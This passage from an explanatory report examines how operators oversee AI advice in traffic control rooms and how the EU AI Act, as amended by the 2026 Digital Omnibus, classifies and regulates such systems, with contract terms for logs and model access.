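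Wrong advice can also mislead experts. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* reports that wrong AI prompts in radiology and pathology have caused users to reverse correct diagnoses. The three Grenoble managers did very well in Morar's first experiment, but three people are too few to represent a profession, and ramp metering was new to them too.

Evidence from working traffic control rooms is still scarce. *Human-AI Collaboration in TMC Operations* (2025), an American proposal to study AI decision support in these rooms, is listed as "Not Funded". A control room could measure how often its own operators catch wrong advice, but this would be slow in live operation. To estimate a catch rate of 30% to within ten percentage points, it would need about 80 wrong recommendations. If 5% of recommendations are wrong, it would need about 1,600 in total, which would take more than three years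 at Central Florida's rate of diversions.

A simulator could provide the 80 errors much sooner, for example by giving each of eight operators ten bad recommendations based on past incidents. To keep the sessions short, instructors would have to make errors more common than in real operation, which would probably make operators more alert and raise the measured catch rate. If operators still missed half of the planted errors, the control room should not rely on their approval to stop a bad plan.

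## The EU AI Act and agency rules for AI in traffic control

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of the AI systems it classes as high-risk. Providers must also design these systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias. For road traffic, these duties start on 2 December 2027 at the earliest, and many of the systems described so far would probably fall outside them.

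### When a traffic system is high-risk

The duties apply only if the software is AI in the Act's sense, meaning roughly that it infers from its inputs how to produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, exclude software that only carries out rules written by people. Nashville's learned speed-limit policy would count as AI, but the hand-written method it replaced might not. It is less clear whether simulation and optimisation software counts. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026 and lists systems based on "search and optimisation" among AI technologies, so at least some programs like DB InfraGO's dispatching assistant may count.

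Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, one of which is AI intended as a safety component in the management and operation of road traffic. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies in either of two ways:

- its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or to property;
- its failure or malfunction endangers people or property.

The provider, usually the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name, determines the system's intended purpose. Under a recital, the first group does not include systems meant solely for user assistance, performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience.

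The European Commission published its *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) in May, two months before the new definition became law. Under the draft, a safety component must itself directly protect the physical integrity of the infrastructure. Software that only informs, supports or optimises does not qualify. The chapter on general principles, *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), adds that the guidelines are not binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

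Suppose a control room buys a congestion forecast, a tool that recommends diversions and a system that sets speed limits.

The forecast shows expected traffic on a map for the next 30 minutes. The closest example in the draft is a system that analyses live data to improve traffic flow but "does not directly trigger changes in the traffic management". The Commission does not consider this system high-risk, partly because traffic can run without it. The forecast's classification could change if the supplier also sold it as a queue warning, because its purpose would then include preventing collisions. The authority could take on the provider's duties if it connected the forecast to the speed signs itself.

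The diversion tool ranks routes by delay, and an operator approves one. Its purpose is efficiency, which suggests that it is not high-risk. The European Commission says AI that warns an electricity control centre of a likely outage is not high-risk, because an operator decides what to do and a false warning causes no outage.

But the definition also covers components whose failure endangers people, whatever their purpose. For example, a wrong recommendation could send lorries towards a low bridge. The draft recognises only systems that perform a safety function. That is hard to reconcile with this part of the definition, which the Omnibus kept, so a court could interpret the definition more broadly than the Commission does.

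The Commission's examples do not settle the question. AI that finds anomalies in electricity grid data is high-risk if the results support decisions about shutdowns, but not if they are for an operator to check. A translation tool that helps control centre staff talk to drivers is high-risk, although it does not control any equipment.

Whether the diversion tool counts as high-risk may depend more on its approval settings than on its forecast. The Commission's draft treats AI that monitors traffic and adjusts traffic lights as high-risk. If the diversion tool used San Diego's "approve on timeout" setting, it could change signals without anyone responding, much like the system in the draft. The same software could therefore be high-risk in one control room and not in another, depending on how approval is set up.

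The provider of the diversion tool could also use an exemption for AI that does only preparatory work and poses no significant risk. The provider would then have to document its reasons and register the system in an EU database.

The speed-limit system is the clearest case because it exists to prevent collisions and changes the signs without waiting for approval. Its provider might still cite fixed rules like Nashville's as a backup, since the European Commission wants assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm. Those rules keep the limits consistent from sign to sign, but they cannot detect a queue that the radar has missed, so they are a weak backup against the most serious error.

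### Which roads count

Under the draft, even the speed-limit system would be high-risk only if the user is an organisation that its country has identified as critical under a 2022 EU directive on essential services. The same software could therefore be high-risk on a national motorway but not in a small town. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, an article by the law firm McCann FitzGerald, calls the combined conditions "a narrow gateway".

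This condition is disputable. Annex III refers to "critical digital infrastructure, road traffic" and several utilities, so "critical" may describe only the digital infrastructure. If so, a town's traffic system could be high-risk even if the town had no special status.

An authority may also want to keep its critical status confidential, which leaves the supplier unsure whether the duties apply. The European Commission suggests that suppliers can comply anyway and that authorities can require compliance by contract without revealing their status.

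### The separate route for railways

Annex III does not mention railways. AI on a railway can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product that is covered by certain EU product laws and needs an independent assessment. These laws include the directive on the interoperability of Europe's railways.

Under this route, most of the AI Act does not apply directly to railway products and several other product groups. The European Union intends to write matching requirements into the laws for each sector "in due course". Until it does so for railways, a supplier must follow existing rail safety rules but not the AI Act's detailed rules on data, logs and oversight. The Omnibus also lets countries permit tests of such AI in real conditions if they first set detailed rules and notify the Commission.

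Deutsche Bahn's dispatching tools would probably not be safety components, because the interlocking prevents conflicting routes whatever the software recommends. AI would be much more likely to qualify if it were part of the interlocking or sent speed restrictions to trains. Ordinary software sent these restrictions on the Cambrian line.

The AI Act's high-risk rules may not cover AI used to control metros. The interoperability directive excludes metros, and the European Commission reads "road traffic" as traffic on surface roads. An AI version of Washington's train control system might therefore fall outside the high-risk rules, unless another product law covered it.

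### The dates after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk duties were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus set new dates:

| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| Annex III uses, including road traffic | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU product law, including railways | 2 August 2028 |
| Systems for public authorities that were already on the market when the duties began | 2 August 2030 |

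The EU delayed the duties because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published their first standard for high-risk AI, on quality management, in October 2026 and are still developing the rest. A provider that follows an official standard can be presumed to comply with the Act. Without one, the provider has to find its own way to show compliance.

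The rule for existing systems covers designs rather than individual installations. Suppose a supplier installs its first speed-limit system in November 2027 and sells an identical one to another city in 2029. If the design stays the same, both cities have until 2 August 2030 to comply, while a private motorway operator with the same system would have no deadline.

A significant change to the design ends this grace period, which matters for control rooms that update their software often, as Nashville's does. If retraining a model counted as a significant change, the full duties would apply straight away. This could discourage a supplier from retraining a model that had become less accurate.

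Every organisation in the EU that uses AI at work must already take measures to improve its staff's understanding of AI. This includes a control room whose only AI is a congestion forecast. The EU weakened this duty in 2026, and employers no longer have to ensure that staff reach a sufficient level of understanding.

### What the provider would have to do

Most of the high-risk duties fall on the provider, starting with risk management. The provider of the invented speed-limit system would have to identify foreseeable risks, reduce them where it could, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. The risks include a queue that the radar misses and, less obviously, the sudden drop in the speed limit between neighbouring signs that Nashville's order of rules can cause.

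Training and testing data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also suit the place and conditions in which the authority will use the system. The Act does not forbid training in simulation, but if every simulated queue came from merging traffic, as in Nashville, the provider would have to explain why the training also prepared the system for queues after crashes.

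The provider must write technical documentation and build the system to record events automatically. The provider and the authority must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Six months may be too short. In San Diego, the agencies took about eight months of official operation to discover that the software was discarding correct detector readings. With only six months of logs, they could not have checked what the fault had done in the first two months.

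The system must also reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy and cope with errors and faults, for instance with a backup. The provider must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how its accuracy was measured.

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) explains that human oversight has to deal with the risks that remain after these measures. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the people in charge of oversight be able to interpret the output correctly and remain aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

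If the system worked at Nashville's pace, no operator could review each limit, so the provider would probably have to let operators control whole stretches of road. Pressing the stop button would create a danger if it froze every sign at 70 mph just as a queue was forming. *EU AI Act human oversight*, an online guide, recommends a defined safe state and a tested way to reach it.

The provider of a road traffic system can assess its own compliance without an outside body. An error in the provider's reasoning may therefore go unnoticed until a regulator or customer asks for the evidence.

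### What the road authority would have to do

The authority that uses the system, which the Act calls the deployer, has fewer duties. It must:

- follow the provider's instructions;
- give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- make sure that any input data it controls are relevant and sufficiently representative;
- monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a risk, and report serious incidents;
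- tell affected staff before using the system at work.

The duty on input data would matter a great deal in a control room, where the provider may supply the speed-limit software but the authority often owns the radar. If half the sensors on a stretch of road failed, the authority could not leave the problem to the provider.

Public bodies must assess the effect of many high-risk systems on fundamental rights, but the Act exempts road traffic systems. For example, an authority does not have to check whether its diversions repeatedly send traffic through the same poor neighbourhood. Such an assessment would still be sensible for a tool that moves noise and exhaust fumes from one street to another.

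*Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary from In Principle, finds the Act unclear about the specific oversight duties of organisations that use AI. For instance, the Act requires "support" for the person overseeing the system but sets no maximum number of alerts per hour. An authority could appoint a well-trained operator and still leave that person too busy to check anything during a crash.

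### Rules without an AI law

American road agencies have to settle many of the same questions without such a law. In May 2026, 20 transport agencies and national partner organisations met in Sacramento for a two-day exchange hosted by Caltrans. The National Operations Center of Excellence's *AI for TSMO Peer Exchange Report* covers the meeting (TSMO stands for transportation systems management and operations). The discussion had moved from whether to use AI to how to introduce, fund, contract for, govern and staff it.

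Agencies already differ on who approves an action. San Diego let each agency choose its own settings, Central Florida's design gives a corridor manager the final decision, and Tennessee lets the software act alone within fixed rules.

Agencies can write rules to suit local roads and change them quickly when they cause problems. But agencies can also relax a safeguard just as quickly, as San Diego's did when they switched to "approve on timeout". Under the AI Act, a provider that made such a change to a high-risk system would at least have to consider and document the new risk.

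European road authorities have little technical guidance written for them. Soni and colleagues found no standards specific to digital twins of roads, although authorities can borrow standards for data exchange, communications and cloud computing. These standards help systems read each other's data, but they do not set a maximum error for forecasts. The road operators in the study expected to need three to five years to introduce digital twins fully and benefit from them. If they were right, many will be buying systems at about the time the high-risk duties begin.

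Soni and colleagues identified predictive maintenance of roads and bridges as one of the most promising uses. The Commission's draft is inconsistent on this use too. It lists predictive maintenance for roads as not high-risk when other safeguards exist, but lists detecting the need for maintenance as a possible safety function.

British guidance focuses more on organisation and security. TransiT, a UK research hub that uses digital twins to plan low-carbon transport, held workshops with the innovation agency Connected Places Catapult, and about 200 people from industry attended. TransiT's summary of the advice, *Industry workshop reports set out next steps for transport digital twins*, recommends human oversight of cybersecurity, especially where a twin informs safety-critical or operational decisions. An attacker could mislead a traffic model by changing detector readings, as the replaced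 readings did in San Diego, but could also time the change to do the most harm.

TransiT also recommends that organisations linking their twins involve legal, commercial and operational specialists early and agree on responsibilities before a crisis. Suppose a city's twin sends a wrong queue estimate to a motorway operator, whose software then recommends a diversion. Without an agreement, the two organisations may discover only after an incident that neither was responsible for checking the estimate. The recommendations come from discussions rather than tests, so they can identify likely problems but not show how well the remedies work.

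### No required accuracy level

Neither the AI Act nor any of this guidance sets a minimum accuracy for a traffic forecast. The Act leaves the provider to propose an "appropriate" level. Railway signalling is much stricter. The specification for the Cambrian line, for example, set a numerical limit on dangerous failures.

A single accuracy figure for all traffic systems would make little sense, because a travel-time sign can tolerate larger errors than a choice between two similar diversions. But a provider can also choose a measure that flatters its system. Nashville's policy, for example, scored higher when researchers judged it with its own radar data than with camera data. The Act requires the provider to state the system's accuracy but does not specify which of these tests to use.

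The oversight duty has a similar gap. The Act requires that operators be able to reject bad advice, but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch, and they have the same stop button whether they catch 30% or 90%.

An authority can use its contract to fill both gaps. It could require the accuracy tests described earlier, with separate results for incidents, and a trial in which its own operators receive planted errors. Florida's acceptance tests, which did not compare forecasts with observed traffic, show why the contract has to specify these tests.

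### Access to the supplier's model and logs

The high-risk rules let regulators inspect documents, data and, in some cases, source code. The road authority gets instructions, including how to collect and read the logs where relevant, but no general right to examine the model. Its duty to keep logs covers only those under its control, so a supplier that stores all the logs on its own servers may hold the evidence the authority needs after a crash.

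The Act also doesn't set detailed minimum requirements for what traffic logs contain, as it does for the logs of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features. A log could therefore record that the software recommended plan B at 8:10 but leave out the detector readings and the scores of the other plans. With such a log, San Diego's engineers could have seen the strange recommendations but not traced them to the replaced data.

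An authority could add terms such as these to its contract:

| Subject | Minimum under the Act for a high-risk system | Possible contract term |
|---|---|---|
| Contents of the log | Events relevant to risks and monitoring | Raw and corrected inputs, all forecasts and scores, model version, approvals and timeouts |
| Storage | At least six months | Several years, in a format the authority can read without the supplier |
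| Access to the model | Instructions and stated accuracy | A working copy of each version, so that engineers can replay past incidents |
| Updates | Documentation of the system and its changes | Notice in advance, tests on a fixed set of incidents, and a way to restore the old version |
| End of the contract | No specific rule for traffic data | Transfer of all logs and settings to the authority |

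The authority can do most of these checks without the source code. If engineers can run the same incident through the old and new versions, they can see whether an update has changed a recommendation. Source code without the input data would be much less useful, because most of the faults described in earlier sections came from the software's inputs or assumptions.

Suppliers have some good reasons to resist, since a working copy may reveal trade secrets, and detailed logs can help an attacker or contain data about individual journeys. An independent engineer could hold the copy under a confidentiality agreement and run tests at the authority's request. The authority should negotiate these terms before it signs the contract, because it has far less bargaining power once its signals and staff depend on the system.

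### Whether heavy duties deter useful tools

Critics often object that the Act's duties will keep helpful software from being used, and EU legislators accepted part of this argument. The Omnibus recitals describe the compliance burden as heavier than expected and warn that a lack of standards could significantly increase costs. *Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force*, published by ERTICO, a European partnership for intelligent transport, welcomes the amended rules as more proportionate.

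Delay can reduce safety as well as cost money. If an authority like Tennessee's kept its rule-based method to avoid the paperwork, drivers would not get the learned policy's more reliable warnings. The Act may encourage this choice, because software based only on hand-written rules can fall outside its definition of AI.

Compliance costs could be hardest for small buyers to bear. Suppose compliance costs €300,000 and a diversion tool saves a city €60,000 a year. A city paying alone would need five years to recover the cost. If the supplier spread the cost over 20 cities, each would pay €15,000 and recover it in three months. But the supplier can share only part of the work among cities, because each city still has to test the forecasts on its own roads.

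Supporters of the duties can reply that much of this work is necessary anyway. In the Nashville comparison, an authority could not have known that the new method was better if researchers had not tested both methods with independent cameras. The European Union also argues that the duties address AI-specific risks, such as unpredictable behaviour, and that companies can include the duties in the risk and quality checks they already run.

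The reply is strongest for systems that act on traffic directly, such as automatic speed limits. It is weaker for a forecast that operators can ignore, which the Commission's draft would already exclude. The diversion tool is harder to judge because its supplier can avoid most of the requirements by describing it as optimisation. A city that buys one could still demand complete logs and incident tests without requiring the full documentation for a high-risk system.
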